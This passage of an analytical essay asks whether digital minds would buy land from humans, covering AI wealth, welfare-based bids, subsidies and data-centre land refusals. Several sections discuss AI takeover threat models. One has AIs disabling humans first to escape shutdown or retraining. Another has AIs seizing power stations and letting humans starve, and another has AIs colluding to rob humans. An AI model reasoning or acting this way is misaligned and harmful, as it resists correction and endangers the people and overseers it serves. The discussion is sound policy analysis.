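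In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Trammell and Patel assume, without saying so, that AIs will own hardly anything. Their essay discusses charitable trusts as a growing kind of investor, but doesn't discuss AIs as investors. Mowshowitz argues that if AIs are allowed to own capital, they will end up with all of it, because they will be the best at investing it. A reader's comment on Trammell and Patel's essay adds that rapid change creates new kinds of capital, and that AIs will know before humans do which kinds are worth buying.

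The economist Brian Albrecht argues in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that capital's share of income could rise to 50–70% and then stop, because savers want perhaps 3–5% a year after depreciation and stop accumulating capital when returns fall below that. Rapid progress also lowers returns by making last year's machines obsolete. Capital would take all income only if machines were perfect substitutes for people or if returns stayed above that rate forever, however much capital existed. Albrecht's argument is about the split between labour and capital, so it doesn't refute Mowshowitz, but it suggests that compounding may be slower than Mowshowitz expects.

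Whether digital minds would have the money depends largely on whether the law counts them as capital. In the future Trammell and Patel describe, a digital worker is capital because somebody owns it, and its earnings go to that owner. If the worker owned itself, the same earnings would be its wages.

Korinek's prediction of penniless machines and Mowshowitz's prediction of AIs that own everything could both come true. Most digital minds would be poor because they would compete with their own copies for wages, while a few with early savings or a valuable patent would buy up everything else. Wealth could then be more unequal among digital minds than it is among humans.

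Sales to digital minds would not spread money evenly among humans. Digital minds would want land, energy, hardware and shares in companies. Trammell and Patel report that the richest 1% of American households hold 54% of the public stock that households own, and the bottom half hold 1%. Housing makes up about half of the poorer households' wealth, and it has little to do with making or running computers. For the price of the median American house, a digital mind could instead buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

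Korinek also gives humans a reason to be careful about selling land. In his model, if machines keep getting more productive, human wages and eventually the human population shrink towards zero unless humans keep all the property, machines have no use for what humans need to live, or machines can't do without human labour. The model doesn't show that selling one farm is dangerous, since the farmer can invest the money. But his presentation *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018) suggests reserving some property rights for humans. Digital minds couldn't buy those rights if humans couldn't sell them.

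### A thousand units of welfare and a bid of $50,000

Suppose we could measure welfare, and that the plot from the tax example gives its human owner 10 units but would give a poor digital mind 1,000. The digital mind earns barely enough to keep running and can offer only $50,000, while the owner won't accept less than $100,000. So the owner keeps the plot, even though the digital mind would benefit from it 100 times as much.

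Now add a rich digital mind that would gain only 1 unit from the plot, but would happily pay $500,000 for it.

| | Welfare from the plot | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Human owner | 10 | Will accept $100,000 or more |
| Poor digital mind | 1,000 | Can pay up to $50,000 |
| Rich digital mind | 1 | Will pay up to $500,000 |

If the rich digital mind buys the plot for $300,000, the plot itself produces less welfare than before. Total welfare is still probably higher than with no sale, because the seller prefers the money and the buyer hardly misses it. But it could be higher still if the poor digital mind got the plot instead.

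A rich buyer might not be conscious. Korinek points out that a machine doesn't need consciousness to absorb resources. An AI with money but no experiences can outbid a digital mind that would have a wonderful life on the plot, and the auctioneer can't tell which bidder is conscious.

Giving everyone the same amount of money would not completely fix this. Suppose two digital minds have equal savings and identical tastes, but one gets a hundred times as much welfare as the other from everything it buys. For a small purchase, the most a buyer will pay is roughly the welfare it expects from the thing, divided by the welfare it would get from an extra dollar. Both are a hundred times as large for the mind that benefits more, since it would also get more from whatever else the dollar could buy, so the two minds make the same bid for the plot.

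Super-beneficiaries' efficiency does not by itself make them bid more, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that purchase will send resources to them. A digital mind would bid more for a resource if it were unusually good at using that resource in particular. It would also keep buying long after a human would have had enough, provided it still benefited and had the money.

A utilitarian will think the market has failed here. Moving the plot to the poor digital mind would add 990 units of welfare, and the only obstacle is that the mind lacks $50,000. If most digital minds are poor, the total loss of welfare could be enormous.

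A defender of ownership will say that nothing has gone wrong, because the digital mind made an offer, the owner declined it, and needing something badly doesn't make it yours. They can add that nobody knows how to measure those 1,000 units, and that a developer could build a mind to claim any number of them. A bid is at least harder to fake, because the bidder has to pay it.

That answer is weaker in some cases, depending on why the digital mind is poor. If it has worked for years and a company has kept everything it earned, its poverty may result from an injustice. Even Nozick, whose theory gives need no weight, held that past injustices should be corrected. The digital mind might then have a claim against the company, though not against a farmer who had nothing to do with it. If it is poor only because a great many copies of it compete for the same jobs, Nozick's theory gives it no claim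 on anyone.

### Who would pay to close the gap?

Poor digital minds could combine their savings. Three of them with $50,000 each could offer $150,000, enough for the plot. They would also lose less by sharing than three human families would by sharing a house. If the plot houses computers, each mind can run at a third of the speed, and together they will have about as much experience as one mind with the whole plot. Each then gets around 333 units, and nobody else has to contribute, as long as each mind still thinks a third of the plot is worth its savings.

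Public policy could make pooling easier. Trammell and Patel suggest letting some banks invest deposits more freely, so that small savers earn returns closer to those of the rich. They admit that this may amount to a subsidy through stronger deposit insurance, with the public bearing some of the losses. Even then, pooling would not help digital minds that have no savings.

A donor could make up the difference instead. With a gift of $60,000, the poor digital mind could offer $110,000. The owner would get more than her minimum, and the donor would have produced a very large amount of welfare for the money. A utilitarian donor should want to make such a gift, and a defender of ownership has no reason to object. There may be a lot of charitable money available, since Trammell and Patel expect foundations that spend slowly to receive a growing share of the world's income. But the founders of those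 foundations may care more about humans, or about things like cathedrals, than about digital minds.

Taxes could fund the same subsidy. If human taxpayers provide the money, some of them will pay for a transfer they never agreed to. Taxing rich digital minds would spare the humans, but it would still take property without the owners' agreement. Someone who thinks digital minds can own property in the full sense has to object to both taxes or neither. A utilitarian would tax whoever would miss the money least.

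Subsidies also tend to raise sellers' profits. If the rich digital mind is willing to pay $500,000 for the plot, the poor one needs more than $450,000 in subsidies to outbid it. The owner would have sold for $100,000, so most of the subsidy would become her profit. Subsidies work better when many plots are for sale, because buyers can turn down a high price and buy another plot.

Another option is for the law to require whoever creates a digital mind to give it some starting capital, say $50,000, much as parents have to support their children. Developers would pass some of the cost on to their customers through higher prices for digital labour. Since each new copy would need another $50,000, developers would stop making copies before wages fell to running costs, so digital minds would earn more as well as start with more. But if developers could recover the money from the mind's later earnings,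 the endowment would in effect be a loan.

Governments could provide the endowments. Korinek and Lockwood discuss "universal basic capital", which would spread ownership of AI companies widely among humans, and a government could extend it to digital minds. Existing shareholders would lose wealth if the government took their shares, and taxpayers would pay if it bought them. The government could instead grant claims on unowned resources, such as asteroids. No present owner would lose anything, but humans would have fewer asteroids to sell.

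## Why would digital minds pay when they could take?

A rich digital mind would be even richer if it took the farm instead of paying for it. Some digital minds might pay because they think stealing is wrong, as most people do. But nobody can be sure what morals future digital minds will have, and later generations may drift away from the values of the first. The sale proposal is much safer if even a selfish digital mind has a reason to pay.

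Writers on AI have suggested that digital minds might pay because robbing humans could end a profitable trade with them and could make everyone's property less safe, including the digital minds' own.

### Strike first, or trade

The argument from trade comes from Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They imagine AIs that have their own goals, can anticipate what humans will do, and have some chance, but no certainty, of defeating humanity. The argument does not depend on whether these AIs are conscious.

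If such an AI pursued the wrong goals, the company that owned it would want to switch it off or retrain it, and the police and courts would support the company. An AI that expected this would have a reason to disable humans first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side either attacks the other or ignores it. Switching AIs off counts as an attack by humans. A limited attack risks retaliation, so attackers try to disable the other side permanently.

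| | AIs attack | AIs ignore humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans ignore AIs | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans and AIs face a prisoner's dilemma when each must choose whether to attack or ignore the other. If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring humans. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AIs either way, and the same is true for humans, so both sides attack and each get 1,000 instead of the 3,000 they would get if neither attacked.

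The numbers are illustrative, but their order matters. If striking an unprepared opponent destroyed so much that it was worth less than 3,000, peace could hold without any change in the law. Salib and Goldstein accept that other payoffs are possible and say they chose the hardest case.

A peace treaty wouldn't solve the problem, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it. Courts can enforce small contracts, though. If an AI with legal rights designs a vaccine and the customer refuses to hand over the promised computing time, the AI can sue. In the model, each trade of this kind is worth 3 to each side. That is far less than 5,000, but an attack ends trade, and after 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001.

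This sum leaves out discounting, which means counting later gains for less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would only increase the number of trades needed, but that is true only if the discount stays below 0.06% per trade. If each trade counts for 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series of them is worth 3,000 in total, which is less than attacking is worth. Staying below the limit is harder for a digital mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a human, because it would experience almost three years between daily trades.

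Even when trade is worth more than conquest, a side that expects an attack does better to attack too, because it then gets 1,000 instead of nothing. The game now has two stable outcomes, trade and war, and which one occurs depends on whether the sides trust each other. If future trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side should trade only if it thinks the chance that the other will attack is below 50%. If trade is worth 14,000, that threshold rises to 90%. Salib and Goldstein want governments to grant AIs rights before the AIs are dangerous. Humans would then be giving up work they could have had for free, which is a sign of good faith that is hard to fake.

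Some evidence suggests that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. They also cite research that finds less religious violence today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other. But this evidence comes from groups of humans with similar abilities, so it doesn't show how a much stronger party would treat a weaker one that had little to sell.

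### What would humans have left to sell?

In the model, trade prevents attack only while both sides expect more trade. If both knew which trade would be the last, each would do better to attack than to make that trade. Knowing this, each would attack one trade earlier, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier trade, back to the first. Peace therefore lasts in the model only if no one can foresee when trade will end.

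Selling land would give digital minds only a temporary reason to pay, because humans can sell each field only once. Salib and Goldstein say that trade in resources would protect humans only until the resources had reached whoever values them most. A digital mind that had bought the last field it wanted would have no future trade to lose by taking its money back. Renting the fields out would not help, since a digital mind that seized them could stop paying rent.

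Humans would also need to sell their labour, even to minds that do everything better. Salib and Goldstein think comparative advantage makes this possible. In their example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Alice is faster, but half an hour of her time is worth $500, so she hires Betty. Similarly, an AI that is short of chips might pay humans to look after its servers. It could steer a robot to do the job better, but that would use chips it wants for something more valuable.

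This works only if the human worker doesn't use up whatever the AI is short of. Humans don't run on chips, but they do need energy. An AI short of energy will steer the robot itself if that takes less power than keeping a human alive. Salib and Goldstein say it would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power stations and let humans starve. If digital minds can live on as little energy as Shulman and Bostrom suppose, the most energy-efficient ones would have the least reason to hire humans during a shortage. Salib and Goldstein hope that a capable AI would end the shortage instead, for example by helping to build fusion reactors.

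Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a decent wage. A woman can have a comparative advantage even if her work is worth only ten cents a day to digital minds, but the prospect of losing that won't stop them from seizing her farm.

The model fails for an AI powerful enough to defeat humans with almost no losses. Buying property could help an AI become that powerful, so Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to its rights, such as not improving its own abilities without human oversight and not investing in weapons. They also oppose giving AIs a right to copy themselves. These rules would protect human owners, but partly by restricting the digital minds that are supposed to benefit from owning property.

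### Why not rob people who do no work?

The blogger Guive Assadi thinks human property could be safe even if nobody wanted human labour, in which case humans could live entirely off the land and shares they own. He later defended this view against Daniel Filan in episode 48 of Filan's podcast about AI risk.

Assadi compares humans to Alaskans. Everything in Alaska that the federal government doesn't own is worth roughly $1 trillion, and the other 49 states could take it. They have enough votes to amend the Constitution, and they would easily win a war. Assadi accepts that they hold back partly because they care about Alaskans. But he thinks the main reason is that if they took Alaska's property, people everywhere else would wonder who was next, and would stop working and investing.

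When the Bolsheviks confiscated land and factories after 1917, industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, according to the figures Assadi gave Filan. A world war and a civil war contributed to that collapse, so confiscation alone would probably have done less damage.

Assadi expects AIs to reason the way the other Americans do. There will be many kinds of AI, and better ones will keep replacing them. An AI that works for a living today will one day be obsolete and have to live off its savings, just like the humans. If stronger AIs rob humans for being useless, it can expect to be robbed too once it is obsolete. It therefore has a reason to defend human property even if it doesn't care about humans and never trades with them.

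Assadi names three cases in which this could fail. In one, a single AI outgrows the rest of the world so quickly that it needs nobody else, so it could take everything without being hurt by others' fear. Assadi puts the chance of a sudden, self-reinforcing jump in AI abilities at 5–10%, but this is a personal guess based partly on estimates he calls extremely noisy.

Another danger is that AIs become so good at cooperating that they can rob humans and reliably promise never to rob one another. Assadi doubts that they could trust each other that much, because they would still keep secrets and find it hard to bind their future selves. They might jointly build another AI to enforce their agreements, but one of them could hide a flaw in it. He thinks humans can cope with AIs that are merely much better than humans at cooperating. Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on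 the beach, and it doesn't take his ice cream. But Amazon is subject to courts it doesn't control, and the man would be less safe if it controlled them.

The remaining case is a rule that protects property only if an AI owns it. Every AI could understand such a rule, and none would have to fear it. Assadi replies that people could draw the line between allies and enemies in many ways, most of which never lead to war, and that humans and AIs will probably belong to the same organisations. He thinks the line between humans and AIs would matter most if humans kept AIs as slaves. That line would also be blurry, since a simulated human brain could fall on either side.

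Assadi's historical evidence is mixed. Conquerors have seldom taken everything, and some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule. But British colonists in Tasmania killed or removed nearly all of the island's Aboriginal population in the 19th century. Assadi attributes this to the enormous gap in technology and the lack of a shared legal system, and he expects AIs to develop gradually within the existing legal system. When Filan pressed him, he agreed that taking part of a weaker group's property can make economic sense. Even if his argument shows that digital minds wouldn't take everything, they might still take a tenth. He guessed the risk of something like human extinction or slavery at 5–10% if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice as high if they didn't.

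### Could AIs rob only the useless?

Filan thinks, contrary to Assadi, that AIs could rob humans without endangering working AIs if they agreed to rob only those who produce nothing. Humans would produce nothing, while even the weakest working AI would produce something, so no working AI would need to worry. Assadi answers that a working AI would still have to worry if it expected to outlive its usefulness. He also speculates that some AIs might want to retire, though he doesn't rely on this.

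The answer fails if AIs never become obsolete. Filan suggests that designers could make them easy to upgrade, so that an old AI could keep its job. Assadi asks why humans couldn't have upgrades too. Filan's argument is stronger, because AIs, unlike human brains, are designed, so engineers can plan for upgrades.

They then consider a world in which the best AIs do 60% of the work and can never become obsolete, while weaker AIs do the rest. Assadi thinks that robbing humans might lead the weaker AIs to start a general strike, or at least to demand higher wages. Filan replies that the best AIs could get rid of the weaker ones as well and run copies of themselves on the vacant hardware, an option human conquerors have never had. Assadi answers that the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy their own hardware, and that the economy might always need small, cheap AIs for simple jobs. In that case,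 the best AIs would have to build replacements for the ones they had robbed, and the replacements could find out what had happened to their predecessors.

Filan worries that if one AI seized human property, others would follow. Filan imagines that each AI has a 0.5% chance of trying. With 200 AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one would try is 63%. Assadi thinks the other AIs might stop the first one to protect the whole system.

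Simon Lermen rejects this way of thinking in *On Owning Galaxies*. He is responding to people such as Dwarkesh Patel, who he says expect shares in AI companies to be exchangeable for moons and galaxies one day, a belief he attributes to "a huge lack of imagination". He sees no reason why a superintelligence that could keep the universe would give it up because of some old share certificates.

If there is only one superintelligence, Assadi agrees that property law won't restrain it. If there are many, his argument is much stronger for farms than for galaxies, so he could be right about farms and Lermen about galaxies. Nobody owns any galaxies yet, so an AI that occupied one would not be taking it from anyone, and other AIs would have no new reason to fear for their savings.

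### Losing the land by vote

If digital minds could vote and greatly outnumbered humans, they could get human land legally by voting for a heavy tax on it. Suppose a farm brings in $40,000 a year and investors want a return of 4%, so it is worth $1 million. A 90% tax on income from land would leave the owner with $4,000 a year, and the farm's price would fall to $100,000. A digital mind could then buy the farm at a price the owner accepts.

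The buyer would also pay the tax, so it would mainly benefit the people and digital minds who share the revenue. If the government divided the revenue equally among 8 billion humans and 800 billion digital minds, humans would get about 1% of it. But if humans owned nearly all of the land, they would pay nearly all of the tax, even though the law treated everyone alike.

Assadi's argument gives little reason to expect protection against this. People don't usually see a new tax as the end of property rights, and an AI with its savings in chips has no reason to fear a tax on land. Ageing AIs might vote against taxes on wealth in general. But if most digital minds earn only enough to keep running, as Korinek's model suggests, they will have no savings to protect.

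Salib and Goldstein consider the opposite danger, that humans would tax AIs until their property rights were worthless. They point out that governments rarely do this to foreign companies or immigrants, although neither can vote, because it would destroy the benefits of trading with them. Governments have less reason to hold back when taxing land, because it can't be moved to escape a high tax, while a company can leave and a worker can stop working.

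Denying digital minds the vote would protect human owners, but it would be hard to justify if digital minds' interests matter as much as ours. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on votes for AIs, and they stress that they are considering only human safety. A constitution could instead cap taxes on land and require separate majorities of humans and digital minds to change the cap. This would give humans a veto for as long as the digital minds chose to obey the constitution.

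### When is buying cheaper than taking?

A selfish digital mind that wants some land has two costs to compare. If it buys, it pays the price, *P*. If it takes, it bears the cost of the conflict, *C*, and the loss that comes from making property less secure, *S*. It gets the same land either way, so it will buy if

*P* < *C* + *S*

Conflict requires weapons, causes damage, risks defeat and can end future trade. Salib and Goldstein's argument is about the lost trade, while Assadi's is about *S*, the work and investment that stop when others fear for their property.

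Suppose the world's wealth totals 100 units and digital minds act as a single group. Suppose also that humans would sell everything they own for 20% above market value, and that seizing it would destroy 2% of all wealth by making property less secure. The costs of conflict in the table are hypothetical too.

| | Humans own 1% | Humans own 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Price of everything humans own | 1.2 | 36 |
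| Cost of conflict | 1 | 10 |
| Loss from less secure property | 2 | 2 |
| Total cost of taking | 3 | 12 |
| Cheaper option | Buying | Taking |

Human property is safer here when it is a small part of the total. The price of buying it falls with the human share, but the loss from insecurity doesn't, because insecurity affects everything the digital minds own. With a 30% human share, insecurity would have to destroy more than 26% of all wealth before buying became cheaper than taking. With the 0.01% share in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, the threshold would be 0.012%.

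If AIs have settled on a rule that protects only their own property, and humans are too weak to fight back, AIs would lose nothing by taking human property. They would then have no reason to pay for it, even if the price were only a tiny share of their wealth.

Humans own almost everything today, and digital minds, if any exist, cannot seize it. Like Mowshowitz, Assadi expects AIs to end up with most property, and he told Filan that this would happen almost regardless of what humans do. The most dangerous time would come in between, when digital minds could already win a conflict with few losses but humans still owned a large share of property.

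Humans could make that period safer by giving AIs more to lose from conflict. Salib and Goldstein suggest a shutdown system for AIs, which would be useful even if it worked only some of the time. They also suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if humans were about to lose. Such defences could also raise the price of land, since a buyer that could easily take it may offer less.

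Digital minds might not act as a group, though. Suppose there are a million of them, and one could either buy a farm for $1.2 million or seize it. The theft would cost digital minds $5 million in total by making property less secure, so as a group they would prefer a purchase. But the thief's share of that loss would be only $5. It would pay for the farm only if a court or police force could make theft cost it more than $1.2 million. By Assadi's argument, the other 999,999 have a reason to support such a force, but they would have to be willing to use it against one of their own for stealing from a human.

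## What price would human owners accept?

A digital mind that has money and would rather pay than steal still needs a willing seller. An owner's willingness to accept is the least she would take for a plot, and her willingness to pay is the most she would give for the same plot if it weren't hers. People usually ask for much more than they would pay, and they may refuse any sum for some holdings.

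### Why owners ask for more than they would pay

In a typical experiment, researchers give some people a coffee mug and ask for the lowest price at which they would sell it. They ask other people the most they would pay for one. The owners nearly always name a higher price. When economists first pooled such studies, the owners' price was on average about seven times the buyers'. In a later pooled analysis, the ratio was 3.28 overall, 6.23 for environmental goods, and smaller for ordinary private goods.

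Limited income explains some of the gap, as it did for the woman with savings of 50, who could never have bought her own house at her asking price. But almost anyone can afford a mug, so limited income can't explain the gap for mugs.

Many psychologists attribute the gap between asking prices and offers to the endowment effect, a tendency to value a thing more just because you own it. They usually trace this effect to loss aversion. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* pools 607 estimates from 150 articles and finds that people weigh a loss about 1.955 times as heavily as an equal gain. If sellers feel this way about their mugs, and buyers don't treat the cash they spend as a loss, owners should ask for about twice what buyers offer. If buyers also treat the cash as a loss, they will offer about half as much, and the ratio will be about 3.8. So loss aversion could explain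 all of the average gap or only part of it, depending on how buyers feel about spending.

Another explanation for the gap is that people aren't sure what a thing is worth to them. *Value and Outcome Uncertainty as Explanations for the WTA vs WTP Disparity* starts by noting that nobody would ask more than $20 for a $20 bill, or offer less. A seller who isn't sure how much she would miss her house adds a safety margin to her price, and an unsure buyer subtracts one. This fits the finding that the gap is wider for unfamiliar goods. But a gap can also arise without uncertainty, as it does for the woman with savings of 50, who knows exactly what her house is worth to her.

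Some of the gap may also come from how researchers ask. Someone asked for her lowest price in an imaginary sale may name a high one out of habit, as if starting to haggle. Whittington, Adamowicz and Lloyd-Smith report that most survey researchers are reluctant to ask people what they would accept, partly because they don't trust the answers. The pooled studies partly support this distrust, because the gap is smaller among people with experience valuing the good in real markets. But weak methods and hypothetical sales don't explain all of the gap.

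If the doubters are mostly right, owners who get real offers from digital minds will accept less than surveys suggest. That seems likely for a landlord who trades flats for a living, but less likely for a family that has never sold a farm.

### When no sum is enough

*Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Hanemann, 1991) argued that the gap between what people would pay for a thing and what they would accept to give it up could be enormous even if they were perfectly rational. It showed that the gap can be wider the fewer substitutes the thing has. If an identical farm next door is for sale at $1 million, an owner has no good reason to ask for much more than $1 million plus the cost of moving. She wouldn't pay more than $1 million for her own farm either. If nothing like it is for sale, her wealth still limits what she could pay, but nothing limits what she might ask. In *Experiments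 on the Difference between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Adamowicz, Bhardwaj and Macnab, 1993), the gap shrank when people had a substitute available.

A made-up formula shows how the asking price can become infinite. Suppose that savings of *m* thousand dollars give a woman

*W* = 100*m* / (*m* + 50)

units of welfare. Her first $50,000 gives her 50 units, and no fortune, however large, can give her more than 100. She has $50,000, and living in her home adds some further welfare.

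| Welfare from the home | Most she would pay for it | Least she would accept for it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $29,000 | $67,000 |
| 40 | $44,000 | $400,000 |
| 49 | $49,000 | $4.9 million |
| 50 | $50,000 | No price |

In the last row, she would need another 50 units to make up for losing her home, and even unlimited money would give her slightly less than that. The most she would pay barely changes between the second row and the last, while the least she would accept rises from $400,000 to infinity. So a buyer who knew the most she would pay would still have almost no idea whether she would ever sell.

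An owner who depends on her land for food might not sell it for any amount of money. If she eats only what she grows, she can safely sell her field if shops will go on selling food at prices she can afford. If she can't count on that, cash is no use to her. She might still accept a reliable supply of food for life, so a digital mind would do better to offer that.

Owners of the last habitable place on Earth would not sell it at any price unless the buyer offered them somewhere else to live. Large-scale buying would bring other owners closer to that position, because each family that sells expects to find a home elsewhere, and every sale leaves less land for them to move to. Digital minds therefore can't calculate the cost of buying all human land by adding up what each owner would ask today.

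### Farmers who turned down millions

Data centre developers give some idea of how people respond to buyers who are very rich and want land for computers. In April 2025, an unnamed company approached Ida Huddleston and her daughter, Delsia Bare, whose family owns about 1,200 acres in Mason County, Kentucky. Farmland there sells for about $6,000 an acre. According to Gioino (2026), in *Meet the 82-year-old Kentucky grandma who turned down $26 million*, the company offered Huddleston about $60,000 an acre for her 71 acres and Bare $48,000 an acre for her 463. Together that came to more than $26 million. (The Guardian put the offer at over $33 million for 650 acres, which is a similar price per acre.)

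Bare signed a contract. She later said she had feared that the company would have her land seized under eminent domain, and she felt pressured by developers who wouldn't say who they were. Her fear had some basis. AgWeb's *Land Rush* explains that data centre companies can't seize land themselves, but utility companies in Pennsylvania and Georgia are taking homes and farmland for power lines. Bare withdrew after her mother said she didn't want to leave, according to EconoTimes' *Kentucky Family Keeps Farmland as Meta Data Center Plan Advances*.

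The developer worked around them by lining up 28 other properties, more than 2,000 acres in all, and Gioino reports that the local planning commission approved the rezoning. At a hearing in March 2026, the developer's lawyer still refused to name the company. He said people probably wouldn't find out until the zoning had changed and the owners of the 28 properties had signed contracts (WCPO, 2026, *Maysville citizens group promises lawsuit to block 2,000-acre data center construction*). In October, the head of the county government revealed that it was Meta (Kentucky Lantern, *See where data center developers are looking to build in Kentucky*). That same month, the county approved three agreements the project needed (Tate, 2026, *Meta is behind Mason County data center project*). EconoTimes notes that nobody has confirmed whether Meta was also behind the approach to Huddleston and Bare.

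Their neighbour Timothy Grosser, a doctor who raises about 40 cattle with his son, also refused. *Kentucky could be on the eve of a data center boom* (Niemeyer, 2025) reports that local officials asked Grosser several times to reserve his 250 acres for a possible sale, most recently at $35,000 an acre. Reports of the total range from nearly $8 million to $10 million. He wouldn't sign the non-disclosure agreement required to learn more. Farm Policy News' *Farmers Increasingly Rejecting Data Center Bids For Land* quotes a Guardian report that at least five of Huddleston's neighbours refused the developer outright, one of them after hearing that he could name any price.

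In Pennsylvania, developers offered 86-year-old Mervin Raudabaugh $60,000 an acre for 261 acres, or $15.7 million (Ma (2026), *Farmer turns down $15.7 million offer from data center developers*). He instead sold the development rights to a land trust for just under $2 million, which guarantees that the land will only ever be used for farming. Because he still owns the farms, he gave up about $13.7 million minus whatever they are worth as farmland. That is still a lot of money, and he gave it up to control what happens to the land after he dies. He said he didn't want to see the farms destroyed. He might have been more willing to sell to a digital mind that promised to keep farming the land than to one that wanted to build a data center on it.

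An owner's refusal of $60,000 an acre shows only that she wants more than that from this particular buyer. Bare told LEX 18 that the buyer's secrecy mattered a great deal to her decision (*Mason County mother, daughter reject millions as data center land dispute continues*). Huddleston thinks the offer is a scam and expects a data centre to poison the area. A buyer they trusted, with a cleaner use for the land, might have had a better chance at the same price. Some owners elsewhere may also be holding out for a higher bid, which is a problem for any buyer who needs many plots.

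But Bare also gave a reason unrelated to the buyer. She told CBS that refusing $26 million was easy when "it really doesn't buy anything that you need", and that once the land was gone, she wouldn't really want anything else. This is very close to the last row of the table.

### Neighbours who sold

Many owners will sell if the offer is high enough. In Salem Township, Pennsylvania, 96 landowners sold about 1,700 acres for more than $500 million, according to Go Lackawanna's *96 Salem Twp. landowners complete historic 1,700-acre sale*. That is about $300,000 an acre, five times what Huddleston turned down. One couple got $22 million for an 89-acre hog farm. Doyle Watts, who helped his father build the family house there, said giving up his home wasn't easy, but the money let him retire early.

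In Port Washington, Wisconsin, developers paid $10.2 million for 173 acres with a market value of $590,000. Insight on Business' *In a Wisconsin land rush, data centers made them millionaires* lists homes there that sold for four to eight times their market value. Ryan Nowak sold 65 acres for $1.75 million, over $1.3 million more than their market value, but he said the deal looked fine on paper "until you go to replace what you had". His new home is nicer, but it sits on an acre and a half and has only a fraction of the buildings he had before.

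News stories are a poor guide to how many owners would refuse, because a grandmother who turns down millions is more likely to make headlines than a farmer who accepts. Sellers also have reasons to keep quiet. The ones in Port Washington who made the most declined to comment, and the mayor said they feared that opponents of the data centre would target them. In Mason County, where the refusals got national attention, the developer still found more than enough land.

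### Money for the Black Hills

The Lakota have refused a much larger sum, although refusing it hasn't let them keep their land. The United States took the Black Hills of South Dakota from them in 1877, despite a treaty that guaranteed them the land. Federal courts later awarded them $102 million, and the Supreme Court upheld the award in 1980. They have never taken the money because, according to MuckRock's *United States v Sioux Nation of Indians*, accepting it would make it look as if they had sold the land.

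The Interior Department invested the money for them instead. PBS put the fund at $1.3 billion in 2011, but its current value isn't public. When a CNN reporter requested the accounts in April 2025, people were guessing that the interest alone exceeded $1 billion. *Black Hills holy lands still not for sale* (Nauman, 2025) reports that the president of the Oglala, the best-known Lakota band, urged the government not to release the accounts. In June 2026, all nine tribal nations in South Dakota voted to develop legislation that would return federal land in the Black Hills (Perez, 2026, *Tribal Nations in South Dakota push forward Black Hills proposal*).

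In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, the courts applied a liability rule after the fact, and the Lakota insist that a property rule should have protected them. We can't infer from this how they would have answered an honest offer in 1877. But if a digital mind takes land first and offers payment later, the owners, like the Lakota, might still refuse the money a century and a half on, because to them taking it would mean accepting the theft.

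### Is it irrational to refuse any price?

An economist might doubt that people who call their land priceless mean it. If the land had infinite value to them, they would never take even a small risk with it, but everyone takes small risks with things they love.

But an owner can refuse every price without valuing her property infinitely. The woman whose home adds 50 units of welfare would accept $10 in return for a one-in-a-million chance of losing it, because the $10 adds 0.005 units and the risk lowers her expected welfare by only 0.00005. She can compare the home with money, but she still wouldn't sell it for any sum, because no sum would add 50 units to her welfare.

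Other people refuse to make the comparison. Psychologists speak of sacred values when people treat an offer of money for something as an insult, the way most parents would treat an offer for their child. *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports how Israeli settlers and Palestinians responded to imaginary peace deals in which their side gave up something important, such as land. Adding money to the deal made those who held the thing sacred angrier and more supportive of violence. They were less hostile if the other side made a painful symbolic concession of its own. A digital mind that raised its bid after every refusal could therefore make a sale less likely. Huddleston called the repeated offers she received "mind harassment".

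The philosopher Joseph Raz defended this kind of refusal in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argued that being unwilling to put a price on a friendship is part of being a friend. He also thought that some options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Suppose a farmer can't say whether $5 million would be better or worse than keeping her farm. If the two were equally good, $5.1 million would be better than the farm, so if she still can't say, they weren't equal. She may then have no exact minimum price, only a wide range of prices she could reasonably accept or refuse.

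This makes refusal reasonable, but it creates a problem for the economic case for sale, which measures her loss by the lowest price she would accept. If she has no such price, we can't use the Kaldor–Hicks test to determine whether a seizure would be efficient. A rule that requires her agreement still works, because she only has to say yes or no.

A utilitarian can object that money can also help other people. Huddleston could have sold her 71 acres and given away $4 million, which would have done far more good than one more cattle farm. Perhaps she should have, but refusing to sell makes her at most ungenerous, not irrational, and people are allowed to be ungenerous with what they own.

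### What abundance would do to the price

If digital minds made the economy much richer, human owners would probably need the money from a sale less. Suppose the woman's home adds 20 units to her welfare. With savings of $50,000, she would sell it for $67,000. As she gets richer, each extra dollar adds less to her welfare, so her price goes up.

Abundance could also make moving easier. Robots might build her a near-copy of the house somewhere just as pretty, for almost nothing. The last column of the table covers the case where this free replacement would give her 15 of the 20 units.

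| Her savings | Least she would accept with no replacement | Least she would accept with a free replacement |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $67,000 | $11,000 |
| $100,000 | $225,000 | $26,000 |
| $200,000 | No price | $83,000 |
| $950,000 | No price | No price |

With the replacement, a sale is possible again at $200,000, but not at $950,000. Once she has nearly everything money can give her, more money can't make up for even a small loss, so only an almost perfect replacement would do. Some things have no such replacement. Robots could copy Huddleston's log cabin, but she and her husband wouldn't have built the copy.

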